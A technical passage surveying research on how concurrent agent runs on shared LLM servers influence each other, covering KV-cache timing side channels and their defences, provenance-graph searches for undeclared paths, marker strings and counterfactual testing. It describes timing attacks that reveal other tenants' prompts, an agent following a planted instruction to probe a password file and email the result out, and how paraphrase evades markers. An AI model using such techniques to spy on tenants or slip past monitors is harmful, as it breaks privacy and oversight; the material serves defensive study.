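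The two groups got different results for LLM-42's speed when every request needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens in Gond and colleagues' main tests, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests it discarded 18% on Qwen3-8B and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change in the router's scores may send a token to different experts. Each group was also testing its own system against alternatives. LLM-42 still looks like the better fit for a team with a few sensitive decisions, while CoRun suits large test suites that keep every batch full.

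Nobody seems to have measured the full overhead of removing both kinds of rounding difference while keeping the prefix cache. SGLang's deterministic mode supports that cache on two of its three attention implementations, but *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the mode's published speed tests had the cache turned off. CoRun's proof assumes that a given prompt always enters the model in the same shape, but a cache hit would change that shape.

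CoRun can also make one run affect another's timing more. Because it processes new prompts one at a time, B may have to wait for the server to finish processing a long prompt from A. A would not change the amount of B's refund but could delay it.

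## Timing signals through shared prefix caches and the cost of closing them

Before a model writes its reply, it processes the prompt in a stage called *prefill*. A prefix cache hit shortens prefill, so the first token arrives sooner. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference with Qwen2.5-7B on an NVIDIA A100. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

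When several *tenants*, meaning separate customers of one model provider, share the cache, one can learn something about another's prompt without any text passing between them. If a tenant sends a text for the first time and the reply starts unusually fast, another tenant has probably sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Addagada points out that confirming a guess is far easier than recovering unknown text. vLLM stores prefixes in blocks of 16 tokens, and a block matches only if all 16 are the same, so recovering free text from timing is practically impossible. But many business prompts are forms with one blank to fill in, such as an account number. The block size doesn't stop someone who knows the form from confirming a good guess through timing.

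### When the leak changes an effect

This leak influences B's refunds only if something acts on the timing, which can happen by accident. Suppose the shop's runtime switches B to a smaller model whenever the first token takes longer than half a second. A has just sent a prompt with the same long instructions, so B's reply starts quickly and B keeps the larger model, which refunds $40 where the smaller one would have refunded $180.

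A rival shop's pricing agent on the same provider might also deliberately use response times to learn that the first shop has been asking about a kettle recall. If the agent then cuts the rival's kettle prices, that cut is an authorised effect of the rival's run, and the first shop's run belongs in its influence set. No label would show this, because no data passed between the runs to carry one.

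If B ignores the timing, A's prompt leaks without changing what B does, though B's refund may still go out a tenth of a second sooner. That counts as a change if the effects being compared include exact times. An operator who cares only about effects could therefore keep the shared cache and stop runs from acting on response times. This is hard to enforce on an agent that can run its own code, and the shop can't control another company's agent.

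### What a busy server does to the signal

On a busy server, response times also depend on the queue and on the other requests in the batch. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measures how much this obscures the signal. The study compared pairs of uncached and cached requests on a live vLLM server running an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, adding 0, 2, 4 or 8 artificial clients to the real users' traffic.

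The table shows *Cohen's d* (the difference between the two average times divided by their spread) and how often the cached request was the faster of the pair.

| Added clients | Cohen's d | Cached request faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% |

Most of the loss came with the first two clients. The later drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

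In a second experiment of 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied the share of each request's duration that overlapped with the added load. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen cached request is faster than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is chance level. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over nine pairs.

| Overlap with added load | AUROC | Accuracy, one pair | Accuracy, nine pairs |
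|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 39% | 0.564 | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

The signal was weakest at intermediate load and partly recovered when the load was constant. Abu Bakar suspects that bursts weaken it most, because one request of a pair may hit a burst that the other misses. Variation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted the loss of signal better than the amount of overlap did, but he could not inspect the scheduler to confirm the cause. He calculated the nine-pair figures assuming independent errors, and bursts that affect several neighbouring pairs would make voting less useful than the table suggests.

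The drop also appeared on a vLLM deployment across two machines, where *d* fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive. The study has one author. It covers one family of models on one type of graphics processor, so the percentages may not carry over to other servers.

### Whether noise counts as protection

Abu Bakar says that noise doesn't close the timing channel, because the operator does not control it, it fades when demand is low, and repeated measurements partly average it out. A stronger reason is that his figures cover only the response time of the request that hits the cache, and the saved time also shows up elsewhere.

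Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, replayed recorded production traffic on a vLLM server and tested methods of detecting whether a text was cached. They scored each method by its *advantage*, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. With this traffic at up to half the server's capacity and a text of 1,024 tokens, the request's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while a single attempt using the timing of other requests gave at least 0.98. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage from timing other requests fell to between 0.66 and 0.98 across text lengths and runs, partly because the server had already evicted some of the cached text.

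Deliberate noise has to be very large to help. Addagada's simulations included random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao found that this noise left the advantage above 0.98 under load. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, they had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the cached text's length and the measurement method.

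Noise from contention is an especially poor way to stop runs from influencing each other, because contention is itself one run affecting another's timing. If run A's traffic hides whether a text is cached, it does so by making run B's response times less predictable.

### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to stop tenants from sharing cache entries. The server adds a different secret value, a *salt*, to each tenant's cache keys, so the same text from two tenants gets unrelated keys and one tenant's request can't hit another's entry.

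The cost depends on how much text tenants have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured cache reuse in three collections of prompts:

| Dataset | Reuse within one user | Reuse across users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0.0% | 63.1% |

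Separate caches keep the first kind of reuse and lose the second. In Chu and colleagues' tests, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found an increase of 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their server reached its limit at about 14 requests per second with separate caches, while a shared cache allowed about 1.6 times the throughput.

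A salt for each tenant doesn't isolate A from B, because both work for the same shop. vLLM accepts a salt with each request, so the shop could give every run its own salt. Each run would still reuse the cache from its own conversation, but it would have to process the shop's standard instructions from scratch.

Addagada's KVGov derives each tenant's salt from a secret on the server. To keep some sharing, the server can leave a common opening unsalted and add the salt at the first block where tenants' prompts may differ. Each block's key depends on the one before it, so tenants' cache entries stay separate from that point on. For a 2,000-token common opening and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a first-token time of 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With a 1,500-token opening and the same total length, 63% of the benefit remains. He calculated these figures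 from timings without the defence, and evaluated KVGov itself only in simulation. Timing can still reveal use of the common opening, so this works only if who uses it does not need to be secret.

### Sharing some entries and watching the rest

SafeKV, a system from Chu and colleagues, controls sharing separately for each cache entry. It marks every new entry as private to its creator, then checks the text in the background with pattern rules, a small language model and, for doubtful cases, the main model. If the text seems harmless, SafeKV shares the entry with everyone.

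In conversations with some private content, separate caches increased the time to first token by 50% on Qwen3-235B and 118% on DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%, and its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

SafeKV's protection depends on how accurately it identifies private text. Chu and colleagues report that it prevented an attacker from reliably telling cached from uncached text in over 94% of measurement periods. But on longer prompts, where privacy depended on context, the small model's accuracy dropped to about 50%. The main model was much more accurate, but it checks only the cases that the small model classifies with low confidence.

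As a fallback, SafeKV makes a shared entry private again if its use looks suspicious, but the paper gives two opposite rules for deciding this. The design section treats many different users per hit as suspicious when the entry previously had one user, while the security analysis treats few users per hit as suspicious. An attacker could avoid the second rule by spreading requests over several accounts, so an operator would need to know which rule is running.

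CacheSolidarity, a defence from March 2026, also records who owns each entry. As Sun and Xiao describe it, the server allows the first hit by another tenant, then flags the entry and cuts later hits short. This limits how much a tenant can learn from repeated attempts, but it also prevents most repeated reuse between tenants. It doesn't protect the first hit, which Sun and Xiao detected with an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leak information, because a later request runs faster or slower depending on where an earlier tenant's request left a flag. Sun and Xiao detected this difference with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. They kept the protection on at all times, after fixing a fault in the public code that left old flags on reused memory.

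### Delaying the reply

Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps one shared cache and changes only when replies leave the server. It works in four steps:

1. The operator marks some prefixes, or a whole service, as sensitive.
2. For each user, Mirage counts how many different continuations of a sensitive prefix the user has tried. The count fades over time.
3. By default, the first continuation gets a normal reply. A second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown for that user and prefix.
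4. During a lockdown, Mirage holds back fast replies until about the time by which 97% of uncached replies would have started. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

The processor still skips the cached work under Mirage, so ordinary users keep nearly all the speed of sharing. The median time to first token for public prompts was 55.2 milliseconds with Mirage and 54.4 milliseconds without a defence. For a sensitive prefix on Llama-3-8B, the first visit took 150 milliseconds and a request during a lockdown took 418 milliseconds. Three published attacks succeeded in up to 92.4% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.4% with Mirage.

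Its guarantee depends on three conditions: a lockdown covers every attempt after the free one, the gaps between tokens add no information to the first token's timing, and the first-token times of cached and uncached replies differ in distribution by at most δ. If these hold, no test on a single delayed reply has an advantage above δ. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from their strongest test, but acknowledge that a better test could find a larger difference.

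The unpenalized first guess matters more for influence than for stealing text. Yan and Zhang correctly reason that one guess is useless against a long secret, but the rival shop needs only one to learn whether anyone has asked about the recalled kettle. Each authenticated user also has a separate count, so a company with several accounts gets several unpenalized guesses.

### Why hiding a hit also hides its benefit

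Sun and Xiao start from noninterference. To hide a cache hit, the server must ensure that everything tenants see afterwards, including the timing of all their later requests, has the same distribution as if the request had missed.

Most defences deal only with the request that hits the cache, but a hit also speeds up the requests queued behind it. A typical server processes requests in order and never idles while work is waiting, so each of those requests finishes earlier by the full time saved. In one test on an otherwise idle server, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, and delaying the reply to the first request would not have changed that.

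The same argument seems to apply to Mirage, although Sun and Xiao did not test it. Mirage's main advantage is that the processor starts other work immediately while a reply waits at the gateway. Unless Mirage also delays the replies from that work, they arrive earlier than they would have after a cache miss.

Sun and Xiao then prove a limit that doesn't depend on any particular defence. Let ε be the largest advantage that any tenant within the provider's rate limits can get in telling whether one other tenant has sent a given text. Suppose *k* other tenants have sent it, and replace it with fresh text in their prompts, one tenant at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution of what the observing tenant sees by at most ε, so all of them together change it by at most *k*ε. By then nobody else has the text, and the observing tenant has no benefit from sharing. If the benefit is a time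 saving on a scale that runs from 0 to *R*, then

average time saved ≤ *R* × *k* × ε.

At ε = 0, which means perfect hiding, the tenant saves nothing. For popular text, the limit on savings loosens quickly as ε grows. With times capped at one second and 49 other tenants, the average saving is at most 49 milliseconds at ε = 0.001 and 490 milliseconds at ε = 0.01. The second limit exceeds the roughly 300 milliseconds that a 4,096-token hit saved on Sun and Xiao's hardware, so the proof does not rule out a useful saving with a small leak when many tenants share a text.

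A provider can still hide hits completely and keep the savings for itself. In Sun and Xiao's design, a simulated scheduler treats every hit between tenants as a miss, and the real server releases each output at the simulated time. Tenants then wait as long as they would with separate caches, while the provider gets some idle processor time. Because the provider can't predict exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it must add a small safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that, on a server kept full of new prompts, these margins use up the processor time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

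How far the argument reaches depends on several assumptions:

- *Scheduling.* The forward shift requires a server that takes requests in order. Sun and Xiao found this to be the default in all ten schedulers they examined, but a server that reorders requests may behave differently.
- *Load.* ε covers the worst case, including an idle server. A defence could fail this standard and still leak little at busy times, although the tests at half capacity suggest that "busy" has to mean very busy.
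- *Several servers.* When a router spread requests evenly over four servers regardless of their caches, a single attempt had an advantage of at most 0.11. Ordinary users lost cache hits for the same reason, so this did not preserve the benefit either.
- *Model type.* The proofs assume that the time for a step doesn't depend on the content of the text, which excludes mixture-of-experts models. The leak still appeared on the one such model they tested.
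- *Behaviour.* The observed tenant's output lengths must be fixed, and the timing and length of its later requests must not depend on what its replies say.

The last assumption fails for agents, because they choose each call after reading the previous reply. A's workload can therefore reveal something about A's data even if every run has its own cache. Perfect hiding is harder for agents than the proofs imply, and separate caches close only the leak that comes from reuse.

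Sun and Xiao tested only their own servers, not any commercial service. They recommend that parties needing isolation have separate caches and share between them only by explicit choice. For the shop, this would mean giving each prefix that several roles may share its own entry in the channel manifest.

### What fifty separate caches cost

Suppose 50 tenants use the same 10,000-token system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request. If they share a cache, the server processes the prompt once and stores one copy. Giving each tenant a separate cache raises this to 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 tokens and 50 copies, an increase of 490,000 tokens of prefill and 49 copies.

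Sun and Xiao measured a prefill time of about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B on an L40S graphics card. At that speed, the extra prefill takes about 36 seconds of GPU time. Memory may be the bigger problem. The model stores about 131 kilobytes of keys and values per token at 16-bit precision, or 1.3 gigabytes per copy, so the 49 extra copies need about 64 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 48 gigabytes.

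How often the server pays for the prefill depends on how long entries last. Chu and colleagues list lifetimes in 2025 of 5 minutes at Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes at OpenAI, one hour by default at Google, and hours to days at DeepSeek. Suppose each tenant sends a request every 10 minutes, the tenants take turns at even intervals, and each use restarts an entry's lifetime. The shared cache then receives a request every 12 seconds, so its entry never expires. The figures for one day are:

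| Lifetime after last use | Prefill, shared cache | Prefill, separate caches | Copies held, separate caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10,000 tokens | 72,000,000 tokens | 25 on average |
| 1 hour | 10,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 50 |

With a 5-minute lifetime, each tenant's entry expires before its next request, so the server processes the full prompt for all 7,200 requests in the day, which takes about an hour and a half of processor time. A one-hour lifetime removes nearly all of this processing but keeps all 50 copies in memory, where they may push out other entries. If each tenant's requests instead arrive at random with the same average gap, about 61% of them miss the cache with the 5-minute lifetime and 0.2% with the one-hour lifetime.

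KVGov's partial salting would avoid almost all of the overhead here, since the 50 tenants could share the cached system prompt and separate only what follows it. If everyone knows that all 50 use the same prompt, a fast reply reveals little more than that one of them was active recently.

### What a creator label adds

SafeKV stores the creator's identifier with each cache entry and uses it to control who may reuse private entries. Engineers can also use the identifier for tracing. If they log which run created the entry each time there is a cache hit, they can notice a run that keeps reusing other tenants' entries.

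The label conceals nothing from B, because B's reply starts just as early with or without it. It also doesn't cover some of what B can learn from timing. B may infer from a slow reply that nobody has sent a text recently, but a cache miss leaves no reused entry to label. And if B's request waits behind one that hits A's entry, B's reply comes sooner even though B's own log shows no reuse.

A creator label can also overstate one run's effect on another. Suppose A and C both send the shop's standard instructions before B does. The cache entry is labeled with A, but if A had never run, C would have created the same entry and B's reply would have started just as early.

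The creator label therefore belongs with the rounding records, outside B's influence set. The exception is a run whose behaviour depends on response times, such as one that switches models after half a second. Its log should include the measured time and the decision it triggered, so that an engineer can trace the decision to the cache entry that affected it.

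## Finding undeclared paths in the labelled record

Most influence between runs passes through reads and writes that the record contains, although some, such as the effect of a fast reply, leaves nothing to label. An engineer can search the record for unapproved paths by starting from an effect and working backwards. Security investigators already use this method. *Minos* (2026), for example, describes a system that traces attacks back through a graph of processes and files built from a machine's audit logs.

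### Walking back from the refund

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, define the set of events that such a search should find. Cordon is a system that holds back an agent's messages, payments and other external actions until it has checked the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues treat an agent's history *H* as a sequence of events, such as tool calls, results and approvals. They write *e*ᵢ ⇝ *e*ⱼ if something that event *e*ᵢ produced influences event *e*ⱼ, for instance its arguments or its destination. The *dependency set* of a side effect *s* is then

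Dep(*s*) = {*e*ᵢ | *e*ᵢ ⇝* *s*},

where the star allows any number of intermediate events. Cordon applies this to one agent's task. To trace influence between runs, *H* has to combine the records of every run and shared service, with a run identifier on each event.

The dependency set contains events but not the routes between them, so the search also has to remember how it reached each event. It compares these routes with the channel manifest, which should list each approved route as a series of steps from one run or service to the next. Every event that the search reaches gets a status, which is either a position on an approved route or "undeclared":

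1. Start at the effect, inside run B.
2. Step back from the current event to each event it depends on.
3. If both events belong to the same run, keep the status. If the step crosses between runs or services, look for an approved route that includes it at this point. If there is none, the status becomes "undeclared" and stays that way.
4. If the search has already reached the earlier event with the same status, go no further. Otherwise, save the step and continue from that event.
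5. When there is nothing left to follow, list the events of other runs that have the status "undeclared", and print the saved path from each to the effect.

Two approved routes joined end to end don't count as an approved route unless the manifest lists the combination.

For a record with *V* events and *E* dependencies, finding the dependency set takes time proportional to *V* + *E*, because the search visits each event and follows each dependency at most once. Checking routes takes longer, because the search may visit an event once per status. If the approved routes have *p* steps in total, there are at most *p* + 2 statuses, so the time is at most proportional to (*p* + 2)(*V* + *E*).

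Printing every path could take far longer. Suppose a service rewrites a summary 20 times, and each new version draws on the previous one through two separate notes. The graph has only 61 events and 80 dependencies, but more than a million paths lead from the first summary to the last. The algorithm therefore saves one path for each event and status.

The record of the kettle refund has six events and six dependencies. M is the memory service's summarising job, and the manifest contains only the recall flag.

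| From | To | Carried by | In the manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads a supplier's email | A sets the recall flag to "off" | A's own context | Not needed |
| A reads a supplier's email | A writes the note | A's own context | Not needed |
| A sets the recall flag to "off" | B decides on $180 | Recall flag | Yes |
| A writes the note | M writes the summary | Supplier notes | No |
| M writes the summary | B decides on $180 | Memory summary | No |
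| B decides on $180 | The payment system refunds $180 | B's own context | Not needed |

The search steps back from the refund to B's decision, where it splits into two branches. One goes back through the flag to A's email, and every step is approved. The other goes back through the summary and the note to the same email, and this branch has the status "undeclared". The engineer gets this second path, which runs from the email through the note, the summary and B's decision to the refund.

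The email shows why the search must keep both statuses. The route through the flag is shorter, so a search that visited each event only once, nearest first, would reach the email by that route and never connect it to the note. The report would still include A's note but would omit the place where a rival supplier could get a sentence into the system.

### Why A's name is not enough

The recall flag already adds A's name to every refund's label, so a label that lists only names can't show the path through the note. If B had loaded an older summary and refunded $40, the label would still list A, B and M, so a rule that checks names would have to allow both refunds or block both.

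Chen and colleagues make the same point about safety checks in general. If a check can't distinguish a history that breaks the rules from one that follows them, it can't reliably determine whether to let the effect through. Each of their 45 test workflows combined ordinary-looking steps, such as reading a secret, summarising it and sending the summary, into a harmful result. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk its rules cover, so the other checks' misses are more informative than Cordon's perfect score.

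If the label also records channels, the $40 refund carries "A through the recall flag", and the $180 refund also carries "A through the memory summary". The payment system can then check the label without searching the graph. But with 14 shared resources, a label could have up to 14 entries per run, which makes label creep worse. It may be better to put only undeclared channels on the label and leave the rest to the graph.

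### Reads with no recorded writer

The search can follow only the steps the system recorded. In *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, Gallo (2026) formally defines an event's history as the event itself and everything that led to it. A record is complete only if every real cause of an effect appears in that effect's history. Gallo leaves it to the system's builders to meet this condition, because a model of the record can't reveal a cause that nobody recorded.

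Some gaps do leave traces in the record. If B reads version 5 of a supplier note and the last recorded write is version 3, something changed the note twice without logging it. B might also open a file that no run in the record wrote. The system in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also checks agents' actions, labels a source "unknown" if its identifier matches no recorded event, and treats it as hostile. The shop could add an "unknown writer" to the graph for each such read. No manifest entry can approve an unknown source, so the search would flag every path from it. Cordon tries to prevent these gaps by rejecting calls to tools that can't describe their effects, or recording the calls as violations.

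Content hashes can expose changes that the version numbers miss. A *hash* is a short string computed from a text, and two different texts almost never share one. If the server stores a hash with each write and B receives text with a different hash, something altered the text without creating a new version. A hash can also help identify an unknown writer. If the file B opened has the same hash as one that A saved elsewhere, B probably has a copy of A's file. A match is weak evidence for short values such as "yes" or "off", because many runs write them.

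The server has to supply the version numbers. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to propose database changes and state which version of the record they had seen. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. If the shop relied on such statements, the search could trace B's read to the wrong write.

Some changes don't affect the version of the row that an agent read. In two of Zheng and colleagues' tests, another process used up a quota or added a reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. Those facts were in other tables, so the row's version stayed the same. To catch such cases, the shop needs version numbers on every table that its rules depend on, and a record of which ones each check reads.

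### Marker strings

An engineer can also look for unrecorded paths by planting marker strings, as NeuroTaint does. If a marker from A's note appears in B's prompt, some path connects them, even if the record shows none.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use markers to find out which customer of a model provider is running a harmful agent. An investigator puts a string such as "RMA-7T4Q19" where the agent will read it, then asks the provider to search its logs from that time. They report near-perfect detection when the agent's operator isn't trying to avoid it. The shop could use the same method by putting a different marker in each run's notes and searching the other runs' prompts. It should choose the markers carefully, because "RMA" is a common abbreviation for a return authorisation and a refund agent might act on a marker that contains it.

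Paraphrase defeats this method. If M condenses A's note to "kettles from this supplier often fail", the marker is gone and the hash no longer matches, although the influence remains. Cai and colleagues sorted the 200 real flows in their benchmark by the main evidence needed to find each one:

| Main evidence | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
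| Similar meaning to the whole source | 85 | 75 |
| Similar meaning to a short passage | 15 | 15 |
| A judge's view of what the agent would otherwise have done | 40 | 37 |

The table shows where detection gets harder. Of the ten flows missed in the third row, seven had passed through a series of rewrites. The table doesn't show how common each kind of flow is in real systems.

Chocron and colleagues address paraphrase with a *semantic* marker, which consists of meaning the agent needs for its task. On a web page, this could be an unusual combination of subject, layout and style. An operator who strips it out also removes information the agent has to use. For the shop, a test note could report an odd fault in one kettle model, such as a handle that fails only after descaling. M would have to include the fault for the summary to be useful. This test is less certain than one with a random string,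 because another run could have learned of the fault elsewhere.

### Refusals and missing notes

An agent can learn from a refused request even though it receives none of the data it asked for. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a planted instruction and tries to read a protected password file. The system refuses, but its reply reveals that the file exists, and the agent then emails this fact to an outsider. Ordinary taint tracking finds no connection between the refused read and the email, because no data from the file reached the agent.

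Chinaei's system, ARM, adds the refusal to the graph as a separate event. It then draws a *counterfactual edge* from the refusal to the agent's next tool call, to show that the call might have been different without the refusal. When ARM checks a call, it searches for a path from any refusal to that call that contains a counterfactual edge.

In the shop, the refusal also needs an edge from whatever caused it. Suppose A puts the kettle supplier under review, the payment system rejects B's $40 refund, and B then offers the customer $20, the new limit. One edge leads from A's edit to the refusal, because the payment system read the supplier's status. A second leads from the refusal to B's new decision. With both edges recorded, the search connects the $20 refund to A and flags the path, because the manifest doesn't allow A to influence B through the review status.

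The wording of a refusal and the data sent with it can also affect whether an agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 refusals of actions that had become unsafe. When the message said only that the version had changed, the models tried again 48.2% of the time if it came with a possibly outdated copy of the data, and 26.6% if it came with the current data. The rate was 5.2% when the message also said that a required condition had failed, and 1.6% when the message named the condition. The record should therefore include the text of each refusal and any data sent with it.

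Linking a refusal only to the next call flags a harmless call that happens to come next, and misses an agent that does something else first and uses the information later. The shop could instead treat the refusal as one more item in B's context and link it to all of B's later decisions, which finds more real influence but raises more false alarms. As published, ARM's rules also seem to let one refusal block every later call, because ARM refuses the next call and that creates a new refusal with an edge to the call after it. A system that records the edges without blocking calls avoids this.

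ARM blocked three hand-built attacks that a simpler tracker missed, including the password example. Chinaei tested only single agents and didn't measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls.

Missing information is harder to trace. If B asks for notes about a supplier and finds none, the record should show that B read the list of notes at its current version. The search can then find an earlier run that deleted one. But if A never wrote a note, the record has no event to find, and only comparing B's behaviour with and without A could reveal the influence.

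### False alarms

A path in the record doesn't prove that the earlier run affected the later one. Gallo's condition requires the history to include every real cause, but the history may also include events that had no effect.

If "happened earlier" counts as a dependency, a backward search will reach every earlier event. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent provenance, rule this out by recording the order of events in timestamps and never in edges. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) describes a graph in which some edges join each event to the next and others mark actual links, such as the one between a write to an item and a later read of it. A backward search of this graph has to ignore the edges that only record order. It should also match reads to writes by version, not just by item.

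Long conversations have a similar effect. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) presents DeLLM, a system for erasing a chat assistant's memories, which has to find every message that depends on a deleted one. Under the union rule, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 499,500 dependencies. DeLLM instead builds a short context of relevant messages for each new message and records dependencies only on those. With ten messages per context, the total would be just under 10,000. Choosing which messages to include can itself carry influence, as can dropping documents to shorten a label.

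Long-lived processes, such as database servers, cause the same problem. The engineer should mark edges that pass through them as uncertain until the servers record individual reads and writes.

Even a correct dependency may be harmless. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 16 database operations, such as releasing a set of data that had passed validation. Just before each action, another process made either a harmless change, such as an audit update, or one that made the action unsafe, such as a failed validation. They compared three checks, each with 1,600 harmless changes. They also tried five hazards that the third check's conditions didn't cover:

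| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Extra hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| A global change counter has moved | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The row that the agent read has a new version | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| A listed condition no longer holds | 0% | 5 of 5 |

All three stopped every unsafe action that the listed conditions did cover. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmless changes, so the false alarm rate in a real system could be very different from 80%.

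A flagged path shows that B used something from another run. Like a new version number, it doesn't show whether that mattered. The shop could reduce false alarms by listing the facts that should determine a refund, such as the damage, the price and the recall flag, and ignoring changes to anything else. But that would also hide the kettle case, because supplier notes aren't on the list. Nobody expected them to affect refunds, and the search is meant to find such surprises. An engineer should therefore use the list to choose which paths to examine first, not to remove any from the results.

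### Where to start

The engineer should first group the flagged paths by route. If 1,000 refunds all drew on supplier notes through the same summary, the shop has one problem to investigate. The effects matter too, because a refund of $180 deserves more attention than a draft that a person will read before sending. Among routes with similarly serious effects, a reasonable order is:

1. *Routes that begin with an outsider or an unknown writer.* Someone may be able to use these on purpose, and an unknown writer also means that the record is incomplete.
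2. *Routes that carry free text or change a permission.* A sentence in a note can change a decision in many ways, and a single changed setting can block every refund to a supplier's customers.
3. *Other routes on which the system logged every step.* The data did move this way, so the engineer only has to find out whether it mattered.
4. *Routes that include a guess.* Wang and colleagues warn that logged edges and judged edges differ in reliability. If a similarity score or a language model supplied one of the edges, a marker test can check it before anyone spends time on the rest.
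5. *Routes that rely on a shared process or a long context.* The engineer should improve the logging there first and then repeat the search.

A language model can help with the sorting. Cai and colleagues had several models review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, of which 187 were real. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and 8 real flows, while GPT-4.1 mini dismissed the same 16 and 61 real flows. The models were judging whether a flow was unsafe, not whether one run influenced another. An honest note about faulty kettles isn't an attack, so such a reviewer might dismiss the path behind the $180 refund. The model's verdict is best used to reorder the list.

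The next step is to test the routes at the top of the list by running B with and without the suspected influence. If the influence is real and the shop accepts it, the route belongs in the manifest, and the next search will no longer flag it.

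## Confirming a suspected path by running agents with and without each other

To find out whether A's note changed B's refund, the shop has to run B with and without the note and compare the refunds. The comparison depends only on what B does, so it can also detect influence that left no label.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single run may not be enough to reveal a leak. In its example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user's busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, it is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so each offer looks fine by itself, and only comparing the runs shows that the hidden reason changed the offer. The paper proves that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a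 false alarm can't detect any violation of this type.

They also tested nine language models this way, with 30 trials each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked an action and the ninth blocked one in 3 trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

### Four conditions

The shop should test on a copy of its systems, so that every run starts from the same data and nobody receives a real refund. B then handles the same past orders under four conditions:

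1. *Alone.* No other run is active.
2. *Dummy.* A dummy run makes as many model calls and storage requests as A did, with the same lengths and timing, but writes only to a private area that B can't reach.
3. *Real A.* A writes its note about failing kettles.
4. *Altered A.* A does everything as before, but its note has neutral text of the same length, for example about the kettles' colours.

Replaying a recording of A's actions works best, because a fresh run might write a different note each time. The memory service has to run live, since it turns the note into the summary that B reads. In all four conditions, the test harness sets the recall flag to the same value at the same moment, because the flag is a declared channel. It also resets the memory and caches between runs so that notes from one run can't reach the next.

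For each order, the shop first runs B alone once as a reference. It then counts how often the refund under each condition differs from the reference. The table shows three possible results, with made-up numbers:

| Alone | Dummy | Real A | Altered A | What the differences point to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Load: A's traffic changes the batches, slows B down or uses up a quota |
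| 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% | Presence: B reacts to the existence of a note, whatever it says |
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 4% | Content: B reacts to the warning about failing kettles |

Real results may be a mixture. The verdict of "presence" may also be mistaken if the neutral note shares something with the real one, such as the supplier's name. Trying several neutral notes makes this mistake less likely.

### Deciding what counts as a change

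The shop should decide before the test which differences count. For refunds, these would be differences in the amount, whether the payment went through and, if delays matter, when. Comparing the runs' logs instead can mislead, because two runs can reach the same result through different steps.

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how often this happens. They used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and ran a team of agents on clean and corrupted versions of the extracted data. For example, they swapped table columns or added the kind of errors that text scanning produces. They compared 614 pairs of runs across GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B:

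| Sequence of steps | Final answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | 40.3% |
| Changed | Changed | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same | Changed | 15.3% |
| Nearly the same | Same | 4.5% |

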